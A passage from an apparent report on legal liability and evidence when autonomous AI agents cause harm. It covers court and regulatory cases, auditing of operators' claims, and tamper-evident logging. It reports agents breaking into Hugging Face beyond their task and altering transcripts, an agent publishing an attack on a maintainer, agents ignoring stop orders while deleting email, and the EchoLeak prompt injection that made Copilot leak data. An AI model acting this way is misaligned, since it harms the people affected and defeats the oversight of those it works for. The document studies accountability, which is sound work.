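None of these experiments tests "I told it to stop" or "it was right on the merits". An operator who says the agent ignored an order to stop might be blamed less, for having tried to prevent the harm, or more, for lacking control over the agent. People who value the work may accept the merits defence and excuse the conduct, or they may think the operator has missed the point.

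A fairly simple experiment could test all three. Four groups would read the same story about an agent that deletes a neighbour's files. Depending on the group, the operator would then say nothing, or claim that the agent decided to do it, that it ignored an order to stop, or that the files needed deleting. Half of each group would then read a log that contradicts the operator.

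## Whether courts and regulators accept the account

Mock jurors can assign part of the fault to an AI system, but a real court must either hold a person or company responsible for the harm or leave the victim to bear the loss.

In August 2026, days after Anthropic disclosed its agents' first three break-ins, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody is quite sure who is responsible when an agent hacks a company unprompted. The uncertainty is mostly about which person or company should pay. But a Canadian tribunal, the California Legislature and the head of a US regulator have all rejected the idea that an operator can escape responsibility by blaming the software.

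### Air Canada and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim for a partial refund of airfare. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada would not refund the difference, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

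Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just a part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on it.

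The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase, though it is often quoted as Air Canada's own. The airline's actual argument was stranger because, taken literally, it would also have freed the company from answering for its human staff.

After Rivers rejected this excuse, Moffatt still had to show that Air Canada had been careless. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have read the correct rule on the linked page, which shifts some blame to the customer. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not.

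The tribunal calculated that the flights should have cost $979.48 and awarded the difference of $650.88. With interest and tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

The case is well known, but a small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave wrong information. It didn't delete or publish anything. The tribunal's reasoning extends fairly easily to a company that hosts an agent for its customers, as Replit did. It is harder to apply to someone like Jer Crane, whose company combined one firm's coding tool with another firm's model and a third firm's cloud service.

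### What AB 316 bars and what it leaves open

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) made a similar view law. The governor signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. When someone sues over harm allegedly caused by an AI, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

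The section still allows defendants to raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and to offer evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault.

If Scott Shambaugh had sued MJ Rathbun's operator in California, the operator could not have defended the case by saying that the agent wrote the attack by itself. The operator could still have used the fairly mild persona file as evidence that nobody could have foreseen the attack, and argued that OpenClaw's makers and the model's developer shared the fault. An operator who told the agent to stop could use that order as evidence of care. An operator sued for defamation could also try to prove that what the agent wrote was true.

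The industry groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They accepted its aim but feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even when that evidence was relevant to foreseeability or to whether someone else was at fault. The senators amended the text on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available.

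The amendment answers most of the objection but also narrows the ban. A competent lawyer will argue that "nobody could have known the agent would do it," which in practice is close to "the agent did it by itself." But the two defenses require the defendant to show different things. Foreseeability depends on what the operator knew and which precautions were available, and an operator can't prove much about either by pointing out that the agent was autonomous.

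The ban may change few verdicts. *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for senators by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, found no example of a defendant who had won with this defence, and the attempt it described was Air Canada's. The Organization for Social Media Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to rule the argument out early rather than "wait decades" while companies tested it in court. That is a reasonable case for a precaution with few drawbacks. But the law applies only in lawsuits, so operators can still tell reporters that the agent decided.

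### The FTC chairman's remarks

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. On 25 September 2026 he spoke about AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin. According to Brinsa, a consultant who summarised the remarks, Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and said he would keep objecting as long as he was chairman. He argued that people don't wonder how to deal with a tool when it carries out a person's order.

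Ferguson also claimed that when AI companies have described a system as slipping out of human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. Brinsa's summary doesn't identify the cases. The claim fits the Philadelphia police tip reasonably well, because Anthropic had told Claude to invent tasks and perform them on live pages. It doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face, because METR found that some agents joined it despite recognising that it was outside their task. OpenAI can still be held responsible for that attack, even though nobody ordered it.

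Ferguson suggested that the FTC's existing powers over companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers. Brinsa points out that no rule, statute or court decision backs these remarks, so they show only how Ferguson would like to enforce the law.

His record suggests he would not always blame the developer. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake consumer reviews. He thought the provider of a product that also has lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer planned something illegal. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr. Under his standard, a developer might avoid liability when its model misbehaves while a customer is using it, but a laboratory that runs its own agents would find it harder to claim it didn't know.

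### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He opens the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* by dismissing talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable. He says OpenAI knew that its models could find new vulnerabilities and behaved unpredictably, yet removed their safeguards for testing and put them in an environment with exploitable flaws. He says it then ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had got out. He adds that, by its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI had told the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

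OpenAI had already conceded some of this in August, including the missing monitors and the signs in late May. Bonta argues that these facts show OpenAI knew enough to expect an attack. OpenAI says the wider significance of the signs was not yet understood. If the case reaches trial, what particular employees knew in June and early July will probably matter far more than how autonomous the agents were.

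Bonta is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance rather than negligence. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance covers conduct that endangers the community at large. He wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people and organisations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He is also asking the judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

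OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He also cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and its stronger safeguards.

This reply doesn't blame the agents, but it may not help OpenAI much on foreseeability. If every major laboratory knows that its models sometimes act outside their instructions, an incident of this kind is easier to foresee. The comparison is more useful for judging whether OpenAI was less careful than its competitors, though a court can find that a whole industry was careless.

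Days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they accept the companies' description of agents acting without human control and base their accusation on it. They quote Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk on the dangers of AI, and argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. Bonta rejects the "rogue" story that these groups more or less adopt, but both conclude that the companies should have expected the harm.

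As of early December 2026, no ruling in Bonta's case has been reported, so his claims remain allegations.

### Three routes to the company

A private victim would normally sue for money, and there are three main ways to hold a company responsible. The data-loss story from the mock-jury experiment can illustrate all three. In it, a company's AI is working for a restaurant owner when it deletes the order data of the electronics shop next door, and the shop loses $100,000.

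| Route | What the shop has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care, and this foreseeably caused the loss | Showing which precautions a careful company would have taken |
| Employer-style liability | The AI was doing the company's work, and the deletion would have been wrongful if an employee had done it | No settled rule treats an AI as an employee, and the restaurant owner may look more like the employer |
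| Product liability | The AI was defective and the defect caused the loss, however careful the company was | A court may not treat software as a product, or a business's lost data as a kind of harm that this law covers |

Saying "the agent decided" helps the company in a negligence case only if it makes the deletion seem unforeseeable. Under employer-style liability it hardly matters, because employers are liable for choices their employees make at work. The company could still argue that the agent had strayed so far from its task that it was no longer doing the job, a defence that employers can sometimes use. In a product liability case, the statement could hurt the company, because deciding to delete a stranger's data without asking may be the defect.

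Courts often judge reasonable care with a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand, which Htin applies to AI. A party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that making the agent ask before it deletes anything would cost $200, and that not asking carries a 1% chance of losing $100,000. The expected loss is 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000, which is more than $200, so leaving out the precaution was negligent.

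Htin objects that such numbers are rarely available in real cases. Developers can't inspect a neural network line by line, and nobody knows how often it will fail, so courts may infer from an accident that somebody was careless. This difficulty is serious when the precaution would have been a better model, but less so for many agent incidents, where the missing precaution was something ordinary like a confirmation step, an access token with narrower permissions or a delay on deletions.

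Some scholars would avoid the problem with strict liability, under which the maker of a defective product pays regardless of fault. The argument for it is that someone harmed by an agent is even less able than its developer to explain what went wrong. Htin prefers a reformed negligence rule, partly because strict liability could discourage open-source development and fits badly with systems that keep changing after release. Plaintiffs can initially claim both. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit over ChatGPT, which does not concern agents, includes negligence and strict liability claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

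Even after the shop proves its case, the amount it receives depends on how local law divides fault. For example, a jury might assign 60% of the fault to the company, 30% to the restaurant owner and 10% to the shop for not keeping backups.

- Many places reduce the shop's compensation by its own share, which leaves $90,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, the shop's 10% means that it gets nothing.
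- Where each defendant pays only for its own share, the company owes $60,000 and the owner $30,000. If the owner is broke, the shop has to make do with $60,000.
- Under joint and several liability, the shop can collect the whole $90,000 from the company, which then has to pursue the owner for his part.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying joint and several liability to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The injured party would then lose less when a jury shifts the AI's share of the blame from the company to a user who can't pay. But the company could end up paying mostly for the user's carelessness.

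### Duties to keep and disclose records

All three routes depend on evidence that the operator or the vendor usually holds. Failing to produce it can hurt a defendant's case, as it did Air Canada's. The airline disputed Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare but never supplied the real one, so Rivers drew an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline. The airline also lost a defence based on its contract terms because it described them without providing a copy.

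A court can draw an adverse inference from a missing record only if somebody sues and the record would otherwise have existed. The EU's AI Act requires records in advance, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

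The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Agents that sort email or write code would not normally fall into either group, so these duties would probably not have produced a log in the Replit, PocketOS or Matplotlib cases even if they had been in force.

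The EU's new Product Liability Directive is broader in that it treats all software as a product, whatever its level of risk. It covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 and takes effect through each member state's own law. Once a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

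Withholding a log could therefore cost a developer much more than it cost Air Canada, which lost a dispute over a ticket price. Htin describes another presumption that applies when the technology is too complex for a victim to reasonably explain how it caused the harm. The victim still has to show that the defect or causal link is likely.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. The electronics shop, PocketOS and Hugging Face therefore couldn't claim, though someone whose agent wiped their family photographs might be able to.

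In the United States, public authorities have sought records through investigations. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI describes its efforts as "extensive and transparent". Both descriptions could be partly true, since a company can publish a lot and still choose what to leave out. Bonta also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That count depends heavily on what counts as losing control, but it illustrates what an official inquiry can add to a company's own account.

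A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### How far the rules reach a hobbyist

Most of the new duties are aimed at businesses, so someone who runs an agent for fun faces fewer of them.

| Rule | Does it reach a hobbyist operator? |
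|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes. Private individuals also owe reasonable care. |
| AB 316 | Yes, if someone sues them in California. The text covers anyone who "used" AI and has no exemption for hobbyists. |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Rarely, because it concerns business practices. |
| AI Act logging duties | No, as long as the use is personal and non-professional. |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Rarely. It targets manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain, and it exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. |

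A hobbyist can therefore be liable for what an agent does without having had any duty to record it. Without a log, it is harder for victims to prove that the hobbyist was careless. A careful hobbyist may also be worse off, because a log is the best evidence that they set sensible limits.

Exempting private use is still defensible. Few people would want a law that makes everyone with an email assistant keep records for six months, and most of these assistants will never harm a stranger. The exemption is harder to defend for an agent like MJ Rathbun, which its operator set up to interact with strangers in public.

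In American litigation, anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit must generally preserve relevant evidence, and a court can penalise them for destroying it. To sue, Shambaugh would first have had to find out who MJ Rathbun's operator was. A judge might then have asked whether the operator expected a lawsuit when they announced the deletion of the agent's machine.

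## Which records would test each account

Deleting an agent's machine destroys useful evidence only if the machine held records that could show whether the operator's account was true. It isn't always obvious which records those are. An operator can publish thousands of log entries that have no bearing on the statement people doubt.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, takes two questions that professional auditors ask before accepting a job and applies them to organisations' statements about their agents. The questions are whether there are suitable criteria for judging the subject and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained.

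### Four things to settle in advance

A claim about an agent is auditable if someone has specified four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

- the policy that the agent's actions had to meet, and which version of it
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one
- the decision rule, which fixes what the records must show for each verdict

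The claim "Our agent is safe" is too vague to check against logs. So is Amazon's "user error, not AI error", because Amazon never defined either kind of error. Auditors also need to know who wrote each record and who could have changed it to judge how far to trust it.

Most of Zhao's examples are claims that every action of some kind complied with a policy. Such a claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one authentic action within its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that all of those actions complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

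Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default describes the agent's configuration, and a description of configuration can't support a claim about what an agent did. Even if the statement is true, only a record of that day's run could show whether anyone approved the deletion.

### The firm that approves every email

Zhao teaches the method with an invented case in which a firm's agent reads the folder for one legal matter, summarises it and emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email" without specifying a period, a policy or any records.

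Zhao turns this into the auditable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. P-7 requires each such email to fall within a grant, a permission that a separate authorization server issues and records. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

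The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it covers only emails with attachments. It is also stricter, because a casual "yes, send it" doesn't count as approval. So finding the new claim true or false would not quite settle whether the firm's original statement was true.

The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs the permissions it grants, and a mail gateway logs every email that leaves the firm. Four of the March emails show how these records combine.

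The agent's log lists a grant for email tx-19. The server recorded that a user called Alvarez approved that grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and attachment. This email met the policy, but confirming the claim about March still requires the same match for every other email.

On 6 March the agent sent email tx-23, with an attachment, to a press address. Its log contains a confirmation by Alvarez in the agent's chat interface, but neither that log nor the server's contains a matching grant. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, this email broke P-7 and contradicts the claim about March, however many other emails complied.

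Alvarez's click on "confirm", which the firm might raise in its defense, does not satisfy P-7, because P-7 requires a grant from the server and the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation. Zhao also cites a draft internet standard which states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Alvarez may still have wanted to send the email, and the verdict does not rule that out.

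The agent's log lists no grant for email tx-31, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The verdict on this email is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the lost log may have contained a grant. Whatever the verdict, the auditor should report the loss of the log as a separate record-keeping failure.

**A fourth email missing from a signed log.** The agent's validly signed log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The signature authenticates the three entries but doesn't prove that the log is complete. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it didn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. This case is also undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

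### Why refuting a claim is easier than confirming it

Suppose the agent sends two emails in March, both with valid grants. Now suppose it also sends a third without a grant and leaves that email out of its log. The claim is true only in the first case, but the agent's log is identical in both.

Anyone who reads only that log must reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the extra email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't. Zhao calls a decision rule sound if it never gives either verdict wrongly, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" here. Adding signatures doesn't help, because the log is still the same in both cases.

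The gateway's log helps because it contains the extra email. If a complete grant log has no matching grant, that one email is enough to contradict the claim. Supporting the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any violation, wherever it occurred.

The proof assumes that independent parties always write accurate records, and that the party under audit may omit actions but never invents them. Real records are less reliable. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the agents altered a few of the transcripts that METR later read. Zhao has not tried the method on real audits, but suggests that researchers test it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records and counting the wrong verdicts.

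The standard is also very strict, since a sound rule can never be wrong. Ordinary auditors check samples and accept some risk of error, an approach Zhao leaves aside. Civil courts generally decide on what is more likely than not. A question is "undecidable" when the records don't settle it, even if one answer is more likely than the other.

### The three moves as claims

The three moves need different evidence because they make claims of different kinds.

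| Move | What it claims | What would refute it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The agent decided" (in the form "I never instructed it") | No message or file from the operator told the agent to do this | One authentic instruction | A complete record of everything the operator told the agent |
| "I told it to stop" | At least one order to stop came in time | A complete message record with no such order, or only a late one | One authentic, timed message, and proof that it reached the agent before the harm |
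| "It was right on the merits" | The work was good, and the agent was allowed to do it | A failed test, a factual error or a missing permission | The published work and the community's rules at the time |

**"I never instructed it."** A single authentic instruction would refute this claim, so it is easier to refute than the firm's claim about emails. Email tx-23 broke the policy because no grant covered it, and the auditor needed a complete grant log to be sure of that.

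Confirming the claim is much harder, because instructions can reach an agent through chat messages, a persona file, scheduled tasks or notes in its memory. The closest equivalent to the mail gateway is the company that runs the model. Any instruction that affects the model has to enter its input, so a complete record of those inputs would contain it. An operator who runs a model on their own computer has no such outside record.

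OpenAI's statement that its agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed" has the same form. METR's investigators read the agents' transcripts, which are far better evidence than a denial. But OpenAI supplied the transcripts and chose the period covered, so the evidence that nothing was missing came partly from the company making the claim.

**"I told it to stop."** A single message can support this claim. Zhao's assumption that nobody invents entries is risky here because an invented order to stop would help the operator, whereas an invented email without a grant would only hurt the firm. So the message should come from a record that the operator can't edit, such as the chat company's copy.

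Someone has to compare when the operator sent the order, when it first appeared in the model's input, and when the agent last did harm. For Summer Yue's inbox, nobody has published when the order first appeared in the model's input. The screenshot that Willison (2026) reproduced shows commands for searching a Gmail account, so Google presumably recorded when each email went into the trash. If Yue's model ran on a company's servers, that company received each input.

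Those inputs would show whether "Stop don't do anything" reached the model before the next deletion. They would also show whether her original instruction to wait was still in the context window when the agent started deleting, which would test her explanation that compaction removed it.

A dated copy of the rules file shows that a standing rule, such as the ones PocketOS wrote, existed. The model's input would show whether the agent had the rule at the time of the incident.

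**"It was right on the merits."** Most of the evidence for this claim is already public. Anyone can rerun a benchmark or check an article's sources. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Scott Shambaugh as saying that Matplotlib's policy requires "a human in the loop" who can demonstrate understanding of the change. A private log showing that somebody understood the code wouldn't meet this requirement, because the person has to demonstrate that understanding to the maintainers.

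Wikipedia's bot approval records are much like the grant log in Zhao's example, because someone other than the operator keeps them. TomWikiAssist's edits were public and it had no approval, so the records contradict any claim that it had permission to edit, and checking this doesn't require the agent's log.

A log could show how carefully an agent worked. TomWikiAssist had promised to verify its sources, and a log might show whether it opened them. But an article with a false statement is wrong even if the log shows that the agent looked everything up.

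### Records for finding the cause

Zhao's method tests whether a statement is true. Ezell and colleagues propose three types of record for finding out why an incident happened.

| Type of record | What it includes | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Inputs, outputs and working notes of the model, and inputs and outputs of the software around it, with times | Was Yue's order still waiting in a queue when the agent deleted more email? |
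| System documentation and access | Versions, settings, training methods and changes, and a way to run the same system again | Does the agent do the same thing when someone restarts it from the same point? |
| Tool information | What each tool allowed, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after | How did the PocketOS agent get a token that could delete storage? |

They recommend separate logs for the model and for each part of the surrounding software, which would help show why an agent ignored an order. Ezell and colleagues divide an agent's processing errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. If an order never reached the model, the error would look like a failure of observation, although the cause lay in the software that should have delivered the order. If the model received the order and overrode it, the error would be a failure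 of decision-making. A log of only the user's messages and the agent's actions can't show which of these happened.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, as their case study. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public advisories didn't explain how or why Copilot had complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for the user's request, or recognised the text as malicious and obeyed anyway. Ezell and colleagues write that, to find out which, investigators would need the activity logs, the model's working notes and the records of Microsoft's fix. The notes are imperfect evidence because they don't always match the reasoning that produced the action.

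Publishing complete logs would expose private data, so Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to contain redacted logs, the exact version of the system and a description of its tools. Developers and deployers would keep the complete logs and show them to investigators on request. They would delete the logs after a set period unless investigators still needed them, and the period would be longer for agents that do riskier work, such as spending a user's money.

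This approach is better suited to an investigation in which everyone wants to find the cause than to checking an operator's excuse, because the operator often keeps the records and has a reason to select from them. Zhao recommends sending consequential actions through a system the agent doesn't control, such as a mail gateway, which would write a second record.

The company that runs the model could hold a second record, but business customers often want it to keep nothing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had begun requiring business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention. OpenAI was testing a system that would instead send OpenAI a narrow safety signal while keeping its promise not to retain customers' data. Such a signal may be enough to detect misuse, but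 it probably wouldn't show whether a customer had given an agent a particular order. Customers have good reasons for wanting privacy, but it would leave them with less outside evidence to support their account after an incident.

### A worksheet for the Matplotlib operator

Zhao provides a worksheet for setting out a claim before checking it. The slightly adapted version below sets out the main denial by MJ Rathbun's operator.

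| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "I did not instruct it to attack your GH profile" ("GH" is GitHub) |
| Policy: what counts as an instruction | Text from the operator that tells the agent to attack Shambaugh, or to attack people who reject its code. General orders to blog, or to respond as it likes, don't count. |
| Scope | Every message, file and scheduled task from the operator, from the agent's first start until the attack went online on 11 February 2026 |
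| Records and writers | The table of records below |
| Decision rule | One authentic instruction contradicts the claim. Only a complete record without any such instruction supports it. |
| Result | Undecidable |
| Missing records | The full exchange between operator and agent, and the dated history of SOUL.md |
| What to do next time | Keep SOUL.md where another company dates every change, keep messages in an account that someone else hosts, and hold blog posts until a person approves them |
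| Out of reach | What the operator hoped would happen, and how much moral blame they deserve |

Whether the claim holds depends on how "instruction" is defined. If the definition included general orders, the operator's own statement would contradict the claim. An operator would prefer a narrow definition and a victim a broad one, which is a good reason to agree on the definition before anybody reads the records.

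Three parties could hold evidence about the narrow claim.

| Record | Who could hold it | What it could show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, scheduled tasks and the agent's log | The operator | Nearly every instruction | Probably deleted |
| History of SOUL.md | The operator | When each line appeared, and perhaps who wrote it | Only one version is public |
| The model's inputs and outputs | Each model provider | What the model received before it wrote the attack | Not public, and probably deleted by now |
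| Code changes, comments and blog updates | GitHub | What the agent's account did, and when | Largely public |

The operator's own records would have been the most useful, but the deletion notice covered a rented server as well as the virtual machine (quoted in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*).

Two copies of SOUL.md survive, one from the operator and one that the agent posted. Shambaugh says they match, except that the agent's copy lacks the last several lines. The match is weak evidence because the operator controlled both sources. Under SOUL.md, the agent was supposed to tell the user whenever it changed the file. If the agent obeyed, the lost messages included notices of its edits, which would have helped show which lines the operator wrote.

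The inputs sent to the model providers on 11 February probably included SOUL.md as it stood that day and recent messages from the operator. But when customers connect their own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI keeps its monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for only up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* describes a similar limit for such customers. Both companies make exceptions, for example when the law requires them to keep data.

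It isn't publicly known which companies' models MJ Rathbun used. If the same limit applied, those companies would have deleted the inputs by about 13 March, 24 days after the operator came forward. Shambaugh could not have obtained the inputs just by asking, and a court order would have had to come before then. Because the operator switched between providers, each company had only part of the record. Any company's records might have contained an instruction that refuted the denial, but finding none in one company's records would not have confirmed it.

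GitHub's record is independent of the operator and still available, but it shows what the account did, not who gave the orders. The operator published their own statement on the agent's blog, so both the operator and the agent could post there. The shared email account in Zhao's example has the same problem. GitHub may also hold private connection records that show which computer uploaded the attack, but these would not show whether the operator had messaged the agent first.

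Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had asked anyone who claimed the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This was a sensible way to check that a person controlled the agent, but it could not show what the person had told it.

Shambaugh thinks the denial is probably true, which is compatible with judging the question undecidable. The activity patterns behind his estimate make the denial more likely but can't confirm it.

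Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. Here it seems fair for the operator to bear some of it, because Shambaugh had publicly asked for the history of SOUL.md before the operator announced the deletion. The deletion was a failing in itself, though it doesn't prove that the operator ordered the attack, and there are innocent reasons for wiping a machine after an embarrassing experiment. The operator can't reasonably expect people to give an untestable denial as much weight as one they could check.

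### Intent, understanding and responsibility

Even complete records would leave some questions open. In the email case, the records show that somebody using Alvarez's account confirmed email tx-23, but not what Alvarez understood or intended. Alvarez may have read the attachment carefully or clicked without looking.

A digital signature can prove that the holder of a key authorised something, but not that a person understood and intended the particular effect, because the agent chooses many of the steps between a broad request and the final action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call this the intent gap in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They argue that more cryptography won't close it, and suggest bringing in a human for consequential actions.

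Human approval helps only if the person pays attention. Zhao warns that approving every action separately may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes, and prefers having people approve a clearly defined batch of actions. In a 2026 industry survey that Surapani and colleagues cite, only 28% of organisations could even trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

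Records can still be evidence of intent. If the operator had written "make him regret it", few people would doubt that they meant harm. A record with no such instruction is less informative, because people can want a bad result without asking for it, as many participants did in the die-roll experiment by Köbis and colleagues. An operator who wanted drama from a "social experiment" could have written a provocative persona file and waited.

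Some rules are also hard to check from records because they depend on how a text is interpreted. SOUL.md told the agent not to be "an asshole", and no log field can show whether the essay about Shambaugh broke that rule. A person has to read the essay and judge, and people may disagree.

Moral responsibility is harder to establish from records, since a log might show that nobody reviewed a post but not whether somebody should have. In the Matplotlib case, the operator has already admitted most of the facts relevant to carelessness, so the missing messages would mainly help determine whether the operator was also malicious.

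## Whether outsiders can trust an agent's log

Outsiders who receive a log from an operator still have to decide whether to believe it. The agent's own software usually wrote it, and the operator usually had time to edit it. Cryptography can expose later edits with very little overhead, but it is much less useful for detecting actions that were never logged.

### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and with the functions now in common use, nobody knows how to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it.

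A toy version is small enough to check by hand. An agent is sorting an inbox, and its software logs how many emails each action affects. To get an entry's fingerprint, add that number to the fingerprint the entry carries, square the sum, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The first entry carries 0, so its fingerprint is the remainder of 40² = 1,600, which is 603. (A real hash function covers the whole text of the entry and is vastly harder to fool.)

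| Entry | Action | Fingerprint it carries | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Archived 40 emails | 0 | 603 |
| 2 | Deleted 25 emails | 603 | 569 |
| 3 | Archived 60 emails | 569 | 829 |

If the operator later changes the number of deleted emails from 25 to 5, the fingerprint of entry 2 becomes 774, the remainder of (603 + 5)² = 369,664. Entry 3 still contains the original fingerprint, 569, so anyone who redoes the calculation will see that the two don't match.

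The operator can repair the break by writing 774 into entry 3, which changes that entry's own fingerprint from 829 to 647. No later entry contains 829, so the altered chain is consistent again. Even with a thousand later entries, a computer could recalculate all their fingerprints in a moment. The chain therefore protects against tampering by the operator only if someone else has a record of the original fingerprint, 829.

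Now suppose the agent deletes the 25 emails but its software never logs this. The archiving of 60 emails becomes entry 2. It carries 603, and its fingerprint is the remainder of (603 + 60)² = 439,569, which is 889. Every sum comes out right because no entry was altered, so nobody can tell this log from that of an agent that deleted nothing.

### Signatures and checkpoints

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks logs on four levels: unprotected, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. The signer uses a private key to sign an entry, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This stops an intruder who lacks the private key from forging entries.

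Signing a log is less useful against the operator, who normally holds the key. Anyone with the key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) acknowledges this limitation of his own logging system in *NovaFabric*.

A checkpoint is a copy of the latest fingerprint that the operator deposits with someone else, such as an auditor, a timestamping service or a public blockchain. If an auditor holds the fingerprint 829, the doctored chain ending in 647 won't match it. The auditor can detect the mismatch without seeing any of the emails.

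Checkpoints are well suited to testing the claim "I told it to stop". An operator who invents a stop order a week after the incident can't insert it into a log whose fingerprint someone else already has. But a checkpoint only proves that an entry existed by a certain time, so one deposited an hour after the harm doesn't rule out an order invented during that hour. Checkpoints do little to support the claim "I never instructed it", since an operator can keep an instruction out of the log before anyone takes a fingerprint.

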